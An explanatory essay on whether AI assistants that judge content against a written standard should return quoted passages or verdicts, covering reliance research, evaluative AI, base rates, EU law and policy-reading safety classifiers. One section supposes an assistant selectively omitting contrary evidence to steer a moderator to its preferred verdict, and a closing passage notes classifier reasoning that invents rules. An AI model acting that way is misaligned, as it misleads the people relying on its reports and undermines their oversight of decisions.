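# Should AI assistants return evidence or verdicts when asked whether content qualifies?

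## What an assistant can return when asked whether content qualifies

People often have to decide whether a piece of content meets a written standard, or criterion. A forum moderator checks a post against the forum's rules, a scientist checks a published study against the conditions for inclusion in a review, and an editor checks whether a sentence is accurate. Many of them now ask an AI assistant built on a large language model. Broadly, the assistant can either quote passages that bear on the criterion and leave the decision to a person, or give a verdict, its own yes or no. This choice affects how often the reader, the person who sees the output and makes the final decision, decides correctly. It also affects which of the assistant's mistakes the reader fails to catch.

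Suppose a cycling forum has a written harassment rule that forbids members from insulting, threatening or repeatedly pursuing another member, but permits them to criticise what a member has written, however harshly. In a thread started by Dana, someone posts: "That is your third wrong answer this week. Anyone who follows your advice on brakes will end up in hospital. Stay out of the repair section. I will reply to every thread you start until you do." A moderator has to decide whether the post breaks the rule. The line about brakes criticises advice, which the rule permits. In the last line, the poster promises to follow Dana around the forum. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what "repeatedly pursue" covers and on what the poster has done before.

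Researchers and AI developers also need to judge whether content qualifies. Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results against three inclusion criteria and kept 22 papers for *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how people rely on AI advice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and a model rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. Developers use this kind of rating to train and evaluate such models.

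### From search results to a verdict

Jain and colleagues built their assistant so they could show or hide each part of its output. They ranked the parts by how leading they are, meaning how strongly they point the reader towards one answer. For the cycling post, the forms would look roughly like this.

| Answer form | What the moderator sees |
| --- | --- |
| Search results | Links to the thread, to the author's other posts and to Dana's recent threads, each with a snippet |
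| Passages | "I will reply to every thread you start until you do"; "Anyone who follows your advice on brakes will end up in hospital"; two earlier replies by the same author to Dana |
| Written reasons | "The author has already followed Dana into two threads and promises to go on. This goes beyond criticism of the advice." |
| Verdict | "Yes, the post breaks the rule." |
| Verdict with confidence | "Yes, the post breaks the rule. Confidence: medium (70%)." |

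In real tools, a verdict often comes with reasons, and reasons often come with passages. The forms also overlap, because reasons can imply a verdict. If a designer removes the word "yes" from the output but keeps the reasons, a moderator who reads that the post "goes beyond criticism" still knows the verdict.

Quoted passages can also favor one verdict, as they would have if an assistant had shown the moderator only the promise to reply to every thread. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared partial and fuller evidence in an experiment on house prices. One group saw only the evidence bearing on the price band the model had predicted. Another saw the evidence for and against each of three bands, low, medium and high. Neither group saw the prediction itself.

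A language model does not automatically show how confident it is, so Jain and colleagues calculated confidence from repeated runs. They ran their model 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, and took the most common rating among the rest as the verdict. Confidence was the share of those remaining runs that gave this rating. Such a figure is calibrated if verdicts with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Even then, three in ten of those verdicts are wrong, and the moderator cannot tell from the figure whether the verdict on the cycling post is one of them.

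### Four stages of automation

The difference between handing over material and handing over a conclusion is much older than language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four:

1. information acquisition
2. information analysis
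3. decision and action selection
4. action implementation

Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate the four to different degrees.

On the forum, acquisition means collecting the post, the thread and the author's history. Analysis means working out how the rule applies to them. Selection means choosing whether to delete the post, warn its author or do nothing, and implementation means carrying out that choice, for example by deleting the post. An assistant that returns search results automates acquisition and little else. One that returns passages also does a little of the analysis, because picking the lines that bear on "repeatedly pursue" requires some interpretation of the rule, but it leaves most of the analysis to the moderator. One that returns written reasons does the analysis for the moderator.

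A verdict can be analysis or a decision, depending on what follows from it. "This post is harassment" is arguably analysis when a moderator who accepts it can still choose a warning over a deletion. But on a forum that deletes every post that breaks the rule, the verdict also settles what happens to the post. The same is true of screening, where a study that fails a criterion is excluded. For most questions about whether content qualifies, then, returning a verdict automates the decision, while returning passages leaves it to the person who asked.

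Automation researchers now describe systems by their degree of automation, which rises as a system takes over later stages and does more within each. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two degrees in a simulated air traffic control task with 204 students. The lower-degree system highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, including pairs that would pass safely, and participants judged which were real conflicts. The higher-degree system resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and participants who had used the highlighting resolved those six faster. Highlighting is reasonably similar to quoting passages, but the higher-degree system acted without asking anyone, so the study tested a larger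 difference in automation than the one between quoting passages and giving a verdict.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, in a case the reader would otherwise have judged correctly. Suppose the cycling post doesn't break the rule. A moderator who would have left it up, but deletes it because the assistant answered yes, has over-relied. Under-reliance means sticking to a wrong initial answer after seeing the model's correct one. Both terms assume that somebody knows the correct answer. For a harassment rule, that answer can only be something like the settled judgement of several experienced moderators, which is a less firm standard than the one for a factual claim.

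Some definitions of over-reliance are broader. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The broader and narrower definitions differ on whether a moderator over-relies if they would have got the post wrong anyway and then see an equally wrong verdict. Raees and Papangelis call it the traditional view that this moderator does over-rely. Ten of their 22 papers took that view, and another ten exclude such cases. The narrower definition suits a comparison of answer forms better because it identifies the errors that the assistant caused.

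Complementarity means that a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. An assistant can make moderators much more accurate without achieving complementarity, if the moderators using it are still less accurate than the assistant alone.

### Two ratios for readers who see a verdict

To measure reliance in the narrow sense, a researcher has to know what the reader would have decided unaided. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for two decisions. The reader judges the item alone, sees the model's advice, and judges again. They set aside the items on which reader and model agreed from the start, since on those nobody can tell whose judgement the reader was following. Two ratios cover the rest:

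- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the reader was initially wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the reader switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the reader was initially right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the reader held firm.

Suppose moderators judge 100 posts, with these results.

| First answer | Model's verdict | Posts | Final answer right |
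| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. By following the verdicts, the moderators corrected 15 wrong decisions but reversed 6 correct ones, so the number of posts they judged correctly rose from 70 to 79. The model alone would have judged 80 correctly, so there was no complementarity despite the sizable improvement. Had the moderators resisted six of the ten wrong verdicts instead of four, they would have judged 81 posts correctly and outperformed the model.

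The ratios describe how readers behave, but the tool's value depends just as much on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. If the ratios stay at 0.75 and 0.40 but the model is wrong in 40 of the disagreements and right in 20, the moderators still gain 15 correct decisions but now lose 24.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, uses the same two ratios and also divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. For the 100 posts, the result is 0.75 divided by 0.60, or 1.25. A value of 1 would mean that moderators followed wrong verdicts as readily as right ones.

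Real readers can behave quite differently from these invented ones. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and picked the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the verdict, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. They mostly ignored the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw it and 53.9% after, so there was no complementarity in this study either.

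A drawback of this method is that asking for a first decision changes how the reader decides. Le and colleagues list the procedure among the techniques that designers use to reduce over-reliance, because it makes people think before they see an answer. A moderator who opens a queue with the verdicts already filled in has not made a first decision. Twenty of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a procedure with two or more steps, so the literature may well understate over-reliance in tools that show the verdict straight away.

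### Measuring the effect of passages

None of this applies to passages, because they contain no advice. If the moderator first thinks the cycling post acceptable and then reads the quoted lines, they may change their mind or keep their view, but either way they were given no answer to adopt or resist. Other common measures also require advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to adopt the advice, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the person can form their own prediction and consults the AI recommendation before deciding. According to the paper, it is hard to conceive of reliance without something like this.

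Researchers get around the problem by hiding the model's verdict. They record its yes or no but show readers only the passages. They then sort the items by whether the verdict was right and, within each set, compare readers who had the passages with readers who had no help. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used this method with claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some readers got ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, and the model was a version of ChatGPT that has long been superseded. When the hidden verdict was right, readers with the paragraphs judged 79% of claims correctly, compared with 61% for readers without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 54% and 49%, a gap too small to mean much with sixteen readers in each group.

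The results are split by whether ChatGPT was right because an overall average can hide the difference. Another group saw ChatGPT's answer and its explanation, and scored 74% overall, almost the same as the 73% of the group that saw the paragraphs. Their accuracy was 87% when ChatGPT was right and 35% when it was wrong.

The unaided group is essential for comparison. Even without help, people did worse on the claims that the model got wrong, 49% against 61%, presumably because those claims are often harder. Low accuracy on them therefore doesn't prove that the passages misled anyone. In a yes-or-no task, a reader who gets one of these claims wrong has necessarily given the same answer as the model's hidden verdict, whether or not the passages had any influence. Only accuracy below that of the unaided readers shows that the passages pulled people towards the model's mistake. Papers often call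 this over-reliance too, and Le and colleagues score it against a prediction that two of their three groups never saw, but the term doesn't quite fit because people can't rely on an answer they haven't seen.

Jain and colleagues use the same split and point out that it sorts items by the final verdict, not by the quality of what the reader saw. An assistant might quote the right lines from the cycling post, along with the author's earlier replies to Dana, and then misread "repeatedly pursue". The post would count among the model's failures, even though the moderator had received everything needed to decide correctly.

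## The case for returning passages and leaving the decision to people

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks which of two friends, Bluster or Prudence, would be more useful when a decision is hard. Both have shown excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against that option and any alternatives, but never gives an answer. When Miller put the question to an audience of more than 100 people, only three chose Bluster. The vote measured people's preferences and is weak evidence about which friend leads them to better decisions.

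Most AI decision tools resemble Bluster. Miller argues that adding an explanation changes less than one might expect, because it only justifies the system's own answer. It doesn't help a person who disagrees work out whether a different answer is better. Miller also thinks recommendations disrupt how people reason. Someone making a diagnosis normally starts from the symptoms, thinks of conditions that could cause them, and looks for evidence that supports or rules out each one. Given a recommendation, the person tries to explain it instead. On the cycling forum, the moderator would ask why the assistant said yes instead of whether the poster is pursuing Dana.

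Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, a framework in which the system responds to the person's ideas with evidence and need not recommend anything.

### How evaluative AI works

The person and the system take turns:

1. The system may narrow down the options, without naming a favourite.
2. The person picks a hypothesis to examine.
3. The system shows the evidence for it and the evidence against it.
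4. The person can examine other hypotheses, or ask how two of them compare.
5. The person decides, and records the evidence behind the decision, including any that the system did not have.

The third step matters most to the argument. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation early did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

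*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working example of this approach for skin cancer. The user uploads a magnified image of a skin lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. The tool marks features of the image and scores how strongly each counts for or against that diagnosis. The user can then try another diagnosis. The researchers measured how accurately the underlying models classified images, but left the opinions of medical experts to future work.

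A question about whether content qualifies has only two hypotheses, yes and no, and evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the framework becomes much simpler. A moderator who suspects that the cycling post breaks the harassment rule would see the promise to reply to every thread on one side and the line about brakes, which criticises Dana's advice, on the other. The latest version of the framework fits such questions less well. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want the system to rank the hypotheses by plausibility, though "not as a final decision". That may be reasonable with seven diagnoses. With two hypotheses, whichever one the system ranks first is its verdict, so an assistant that leaves the decision to the moderator has to omit the ranking.

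Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore, but accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. Evaluative AI would therefore suit a moderator considering whether to ban someone, but not one with a thousand posts to clear in a morning. Miller also admits that it makes people do more work, which they tend to avoid, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. *Show me the evidence* points out that experiments are still few. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, however, people decided more accurately with evidence on every price band than with a recommendation.

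### Evidence, base rates and costs

Another argument for returning passages would hold even if recommendations never distorted anyone's thinking. A verdict depends on how strongly the passages point to a breach, how common breaches are among posts of this kind (the base rate), and how sure a moderator should be before acting. The last two are facts about the moderator's situation that the assistant may not know.

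Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, separate the evidence from the base rate with a quantity called the weight of evidence. It starts from the likelihood ratio: how probable a passage would be if the post broke the rule, divided by how probable it would be if the post did not. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio. It is positive for passages that point to a breach and negative for passages that point away from one. Bayes' rule then gives:

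log [P(breach | passages) / P(no breach | passages)] = log [P(breach) / P(no breach)] + Σ log [P(passageᵢ | breach) / P(passageᵢ | no breach)]

The log odds after reading the passages equal the log odds before reading them plus the total weight of evidence. We can add the weights this way if the passages are independent of one another once we know whether there was a breach. Otherwise, each ratio has to take the earlier passages into account. For example, if the poster had made the same promise twice in one message, the second copy would add almost no weight.

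Suppose the passages from the cycling thread, taken together, are 8 times as likely if the post breaks the rule as if it doesn't. One moderator is spot-checking ordinary posts, 5% of which break the rule. The odds of a breach start at 1 to 19 and rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. Another moderator is reviewing posts that members have reported, half of which break the rule. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

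How sure they need to be depends on what mistakes cost. A false positive means finding a breach where there is none, at a cost of C_FP, and a false negative means missing a real one, at a cost of C_FN. If the probability of a breach is p, then finding a breach has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and finding none has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Finding a breach is the cheaper choice when p is above this threshold:

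t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. The moderator doing spot checks should leave the post up and the one handling reports should find a breach, although both have read the same passages and neither has made a mistake. Suppose the forum bans anyone who breaks the harassment rule, and the moderator handling reports considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as a missed breach. Then t rises to 0.9, and because the probability of a breach is only 89%, this moderator should leave the post up too.

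| Situation | Base rate | Probability of a breach | Threshold | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spot checks | 5% | 30% | 0.5 | Leave it up |
| Reported posts | 50% | 89% | 0.5 | Find a breach |
| Reported posts, breach means a ban | 50% | 89% | 0.9 | Leave it up |

An assistant that gives the same verdict in all three situations is wrong in at least one. Adding a confidence figure doesn't fix this, because the figure combines the strength of the evidence with an assumed base rate. A confidence of 89% could mean that the passages are 8 times as likely to appear in a breach as in an acceptable post and half of all posts are breaches. It could also mean that they are 152 times as likely and 5% of posts are breaches. A moderator who doesn't know which base rate the assistant assumed can't replace it with the right one.

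Forensic scientists divide the work in much the same way. They assess the evidence, and the court decides whether the suspect did it. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a standard approach, intended for nearly sixty European laboratories, in which experts report likelihood ratios, usually in words. Training slides from NIST, the US standards agency, summarise the expert's task as assessing the value of the findings, "not opining on the competing propositions".

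This argument matters mainly for borderline items. If the passages were 1,000 times as likely to appear in a post that breached the rules as in one that didn't, the probability of a breach would be 98% in the spot checks and 99.9% among the reported posts, and the right decision would be the same in all three rows of the table. A forum could also tell the assistant its base rate and its threshold. That would work well for a single queue with stable numbers, but less well for a general assistant whose users rarely say why they are asking.

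A more serious difficulty is that quoted passages, unlike a forensic report, come without a likelihood ratio. The moderator has to judge how strong the evidence is and then combine that with the base rate, which people are bad at doing. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that even experts commonly neglect base rates, and some of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed struggled with the idea of a prior probability. The assistant could supply its own ratio, but that would be a judgement too, because it depends on how often people who are merely angry write such things, and two experienced moderators could easily disagree about that. So the argument shows that passages leave the moderator free to reach the right decision in each situation, but not that the moderator will reach it.

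### Contested rules and private knowledge

The calculation depends on everyone agreeing on what a breach is. Two moderators could agree on every fact about the cycling thread and still disagree about "repeatedly pursue". One thinks it requires a history of unwanted replies, and the other thinks a promise to pursue someone is enough. Better estimates won't settle this, because they are estimating the probability of different things. An assistant that answers yes has adopted one reading and may not mention the other. If it shows the promise next to the wording of the rule, the moderator can see what the decision depends on.

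People also disagree about how much each kind of mistake matters. Miller compares five kinds of decision support, including evaluative AI, and finds that none helps determine what the people affected by a decision care about. On this view, a person still has to weigh the harms whatever the tool does, and getting a verdict from the tool makes that easier to forget.

Passages also make a decision easier to challenge. Yin and colleagues list contestability among the principles that an evaluative system should satisfy, meaning that users should be able to dispute a piece of evidence, its weight, and the resulting ranking. If the cycling forum deletes the post and shows its author the passages, the author can reply that one of the earlier messages was friendly, or that two replies do not amount to "repeatedly". Without the passages, the author could do little more than deny the verdict.

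However, if each moderator applies their own reading of a contested rule, the forum will treat similar posts differently, which is also unfair. The moderators could instead agree on a reading and write it into the rule. Once they do, disagreement over the rule's meaning is no longer a reason for the assistant to withhold a verdict.

The moderator may also know things the assistant doesn't. Perhaps the poster and Dana ride together every Sunday and insult each other for fun. Suppose the moderator judges that, given everything in the thread, such a friendship is ten times as likely if the post is not a breach than if it is. The combined likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to 0.8, and among reported posts the probability of a breach drops from 89% to 44%. A moderator who has read the passages can make roughly this adjustment without arithmetic, because they can see that the case for a breach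 depends on a threat that now looks like a joke. If the assistant had returned only "yes", they would have to guess how much their own knowledge should count.

Le and colleagues' version of the weight-of-evidence formula similarly lets the person multiply each weight by its importance. Their example is a clinician looking at an image of a skin lesion. If the model gives a lot of weight to dense hair, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the clinician can set that weight to zero. A moderator could also tell a chat assistant about the Sunday rides and ask again. That works if the moderator realises that the friendship matters, and reading the post itself is a likely way to realise it.

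### Accountability and the law

Someone has to answer for the decision. If the forum bans the poster, a moderator may have to defend the ban to the poster and other members, and citing the assistant's verdict is a weak defence. People who hold this view think that a person can only answer for a decision they made themselves, and that approving a machine's verdict often doesn't count as making the decision.

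In a related case, EU judges considered whether a company that supplies automated assessments can say that it only provides information and that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

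The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score already counts as such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with that person (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

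The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Under the ruling, the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and safeguards apply even then. Regulators have begun to enforce this. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a September 2025 decision in which the Austrian regulator barred another credit agency, KSV1870, from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without their consent.

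The ruling therefore makes it harder to avoid responsibility for a verdict by calling it "advice". But it concerns only personal data and decisions that seriously affect people, so it could matter for an assistant that judges whether job applicants meet a criterion, but hardly for one that screens scientific papers. It also depends on how recipients use the verdict. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's account of how lenders use the scores. A verdict that people regularly examine and overrule might well fall outside the ruling. A reader given only passages has no answer to draw on and must reach one, although a very one-sided selection could come close to supplying it.

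*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

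Article 14 supports the demand that a person should have real power over the decision, and returning passages is one way to meet that demand. The article does not require passages, and a high-risk tool that only quotes evidence still has to comply, because the warning about automation bias mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations". The article does not rule out verdicts either. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, which assumes that the system has given an answer.

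### The judgement involved in choosing passages

An assistant has to interpret the rule to choose which lines to quote. If it takes "repeatedly pursue" to include announced plans, it will quote the promise to reply to every thread. If it takes the phrase to mean only past behaviour, it may leave the promise out, and the moderator may never consider the other reading. On this objection, the assistant is still making a judgement, but through its choice of quotes, where the moderator is less likely to notice it.

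Defenders of passages can concede most of this. Miller's own prototype for skin lesions highlights three diagnoses out of seven, so it has classed four as unlikely before the doctor looks at anything. But an assistant that returns a verdict also has to select which lines matter, and if it shows only the verdict, nobody can see which ones it chose. A moderator can compare a quotation with the original thread in seconds. An assistant that quotes also leaves the moderator to weigh the base rate and the consequences of a mistake, and to decide how to read the rule, even if its selection favours one reading.

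But they can't concede that the assistant may select passages to support an answer it has already reached. Suppose Dana had written earlier, "Please keep correcting me, in every thread if you have to," and that this message is 20 times as likely if the post is not a breach. Including it would reduce the combined likelihood ratio from 8 to 0.4, and the probability of a breach among reported posts from 89% to 29%. If the assistant leaves it out, the moderator will reach the wrong conclusion by sound reasoning, and can't correct for a message they don't know about. They may also be more confident than after a plain "yes", since they believe they weighed the evidence themselves.

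The case for passages therefore depends on the assistant searching for evidence on both sides and on the moderator being able to open the full thread. Experiments are needed to show whether models search even-handedly. Opening the thread is a safeguard in any case, but the more of it a moderator has to reread, the less time the assistant saves.

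## The case for returning a verdict

A moderator who gets passages instead of a verdict still has to decide, and may decide badly. Suppose an assistant's probabilities are calibrated and it gives each of many posts an 80% chance of breaking a rule. If the moderator knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, finding a breach every time will be right for about 80% of the posts. Overruling one in four of these verdicts on a hunch lowers that to about 65%, because each reversal has only a 20% chance of being right. So when the assistant is more accurate and the moderator has nothing to add, departing from its verdict lowers accuracy on average.

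The case for returning a verdict is strongest when the model is more accurate than the reader and has seen everything the reader has. Jain and colleagues' model rated 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people, but a less accurate person can still improve on a model by noticing things it misses.

### When less information helps

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested a case like this. They showed real loan applications to 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. They paid the specialists ten cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that the applicant repaid on time or denying one that the applicant did not. An AI model had access to everything in the application, as the instructions stated. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions.

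| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The specialists did best with a yes-or-no answer based on a 50% cutoff, although the full probability contains more information. They also decided about three seconds faster than with the probability.

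This is because people combine the model's figure with their own impression and give the impression too much weight. Suppose a moderator thinks the cycling post is only blunt criticism. A figure of 60% may seem too weak to change their mind, so they leave the post up. With a "yes", they know only that the figure is above 50%. If the figures behind yes verdicts average 80%, that may be enough to persuade them. The drawback is that a 95% now also looks like an 80%, and a more stubborn moderator might have been persuaded only by the 95%.

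Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the reader's own impression of a case, and the reader weighs evidence badly, some yes-or-no threshold always beats showing the full probability. Designers rarely know that impression. When they don't, the best threshold is roughly the one at which they would act on the model's figure alone, but whether a yes or no beats the full probability depends on how often each kind of case comes up. The experiment suggests that a yes or no can do better.

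The study is weaker evidence against returning passages, because every participant could read the whole application and none received selected quotations. The model alone would also have been right 82% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that automating the decision would have beaten any way of advising these specialists. If the reader has nothing to add, the accuracy argument supports removing the reader from the decision.

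In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people checking facts had something to add to the model's predictions. Showing them the model's full probability worked about as well as a simpler signal with three levels. But they gave confident predictions too little weight, and would have been more accurate if they had followed them. The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best combination of people and model would be barely more accurate than the model alone.

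Simplifying information also has theoretical limits. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that simplification does least to correct a biased reasoner in the decisions where information would be most valuable to a perfect one.

### The cost of reading

If a moderator needs 33 seconds to read the passages for one item and decide, 100,000 items would take about 917 hours, or 23 weeks of full-time work. Harder items take longer. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed about two and a half minutes per claim with retrieved paragraphs.

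*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a small model that classifies content under a user-supplied policy, takes about 33 milliseconds per text item. At that speed, it would classify the same 100,000 items one at a time in about 55 minutes.

The forum saves most of those 917 hours only if nobody rereads each item to check the verdict. Defenders of verdicts can reply that on a large platform, nobody would have read most of the items anyway. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts from ten months of the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* At 33 seconds each, reading them would take more than ten million hours. The researchers also picked out 1,000 posts that closely resembled moderated ones but had received no label from Bluesky, and judged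 35% of them harmful.

### Consistency and testing

Two moderators given the same passages may decide differently, while an assistant can apply one reading of the harassment rule to every thread. Majumdar and colleagues gave models four versions of Bluesky's policy, from bare definitions to the full text with detailed rules, and 95–96% of each model's labels stayed the same. The labels that changed still matter, because adding the detailed rules roughly halved how often models flagged random posts. But if a model misreads "repeatedly pursue", it will make the same mistake in every thread, whereas a forum with five moderators might make it only some of the time.

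Consistent mistakes are at least easy to find. The forum can run the assistant on 1,000 posts that experienced moderators have already judged, then count its errors. It can also compare error rates between groups to check whether the assistant treats some members worse than others. For example, it might find that the assistant flags 6% of acceptable posts by new members and 2% of those by long-standing members.

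*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found large differences of this kind between Reddit communities. GPT-4o scored 75 out of 100 at predicting which comments moderators had removed from r/changemyview, a debating forum, but only 33 on r/anime. Newer models may well do better, and the same test would show whether they do.

Passages are harder to score than verdicts. Two good selections from the cycling thread might share few lines, and a tester would have to judge how much each omission matters. The tester could instead measure how accurately people decide after reading the passages, as Si and colleagues did, but would need new readers for every new version of the assistant.

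However, an audit is only as reliable as the labels it uses. If the moderators who supplied the labels were harsher on newcomers, an assistant that copies their judgments will look accurate. Singh and colleagues warn that labels can reflect annotators' cultural backgrounds and fatigue, and that their model may therefore block too much content from some communities. They advise users to audit the model against their own policies and populations.

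### Answering the question that was asked

A tenant who asks a solicitor whether the lease allows pets wants an answer rather than a reading of the relevant clauses. A moderator who asks whether a post breaks the rule also wants a judgement, and has often read the post already. If the assistant could answer but returns only quotations, it leaves the moderator with the hardest part of the work. It also leaves them with the blame, because the developer can always say that the assistant never took a position.

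The incentive is plausible, although there is little direct evidence about it. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that shares liability for errors with the person it advises. The provider does best by designing its advice around whether that person will pay for a closer review, even though this loses fine distinctions in its own score. A developer's choice between returning evidence and returning a verdict may therefore depend on who is liable for mistakes as well as on what helps the reader.

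A verdict can also distort how people assign blame for mistakes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) considers people for whom a mistake is worse if they made it against a recommendation. Such people follow the recommendation too often, and withholding predictions close to 50% can improve their decisions.

Users' preferences are less clear than the argument requires. Only three people in Miller's audience chose the friend who always gives an answer. But when Dreyfuss and Hoong gave participants a choice, 69 asked for the model's probability, 45 for a yes or no, and 35 for no AI at all. Those who chose a yes or no would give up 3.8 cents of their ten-cent bonus to get it. Participants could not choose passages, so the results show only that most of these specialists wanted the model's assessment in some form.

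A direct answer can also be conditional. If the rule is ambiguous, "yes, if promising to pursue someone counts as pursuing them" is a better answer to the moderator's question than a confident "yes".

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A traditional content classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never sees the rule behind the labels. If the rule changes, developers have to collect new labels and train it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a pair of freely downloadable models that read the rule each time they classify something. On the cycling forum, one of them would work like this:

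1. The moderators write out the harassment rule, with definitions and exceptions.
2. The forum's software sends the rule to the model as its standing instructions, followed by the post.
3. The model reasons in writing about how the rule applies to the post.
4. It gives a label, and the software decides what to do with it.

Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a version of this in which the software adds an instruction to end the reply with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the moderators later decide that a promise to pursue someone counts as pursuit, they add a sentence to the rule. They can also start from other people's rules, such as those for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

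OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the larger model's accuracy as 46.3% on the company's internal test, slightly above the 43.2% of GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model. The score understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because each item came with several policies and the model got credit only if it was right about all of them. If each item had ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score about 46%.

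On two public datasets with simpler tasks, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are breaches) and recall (the share of breaches that the model flags), and is high only if both are high.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. In some areas, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner examines. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. A moderator therefore can't assume that the reasoning describes the forum's rule accurately.

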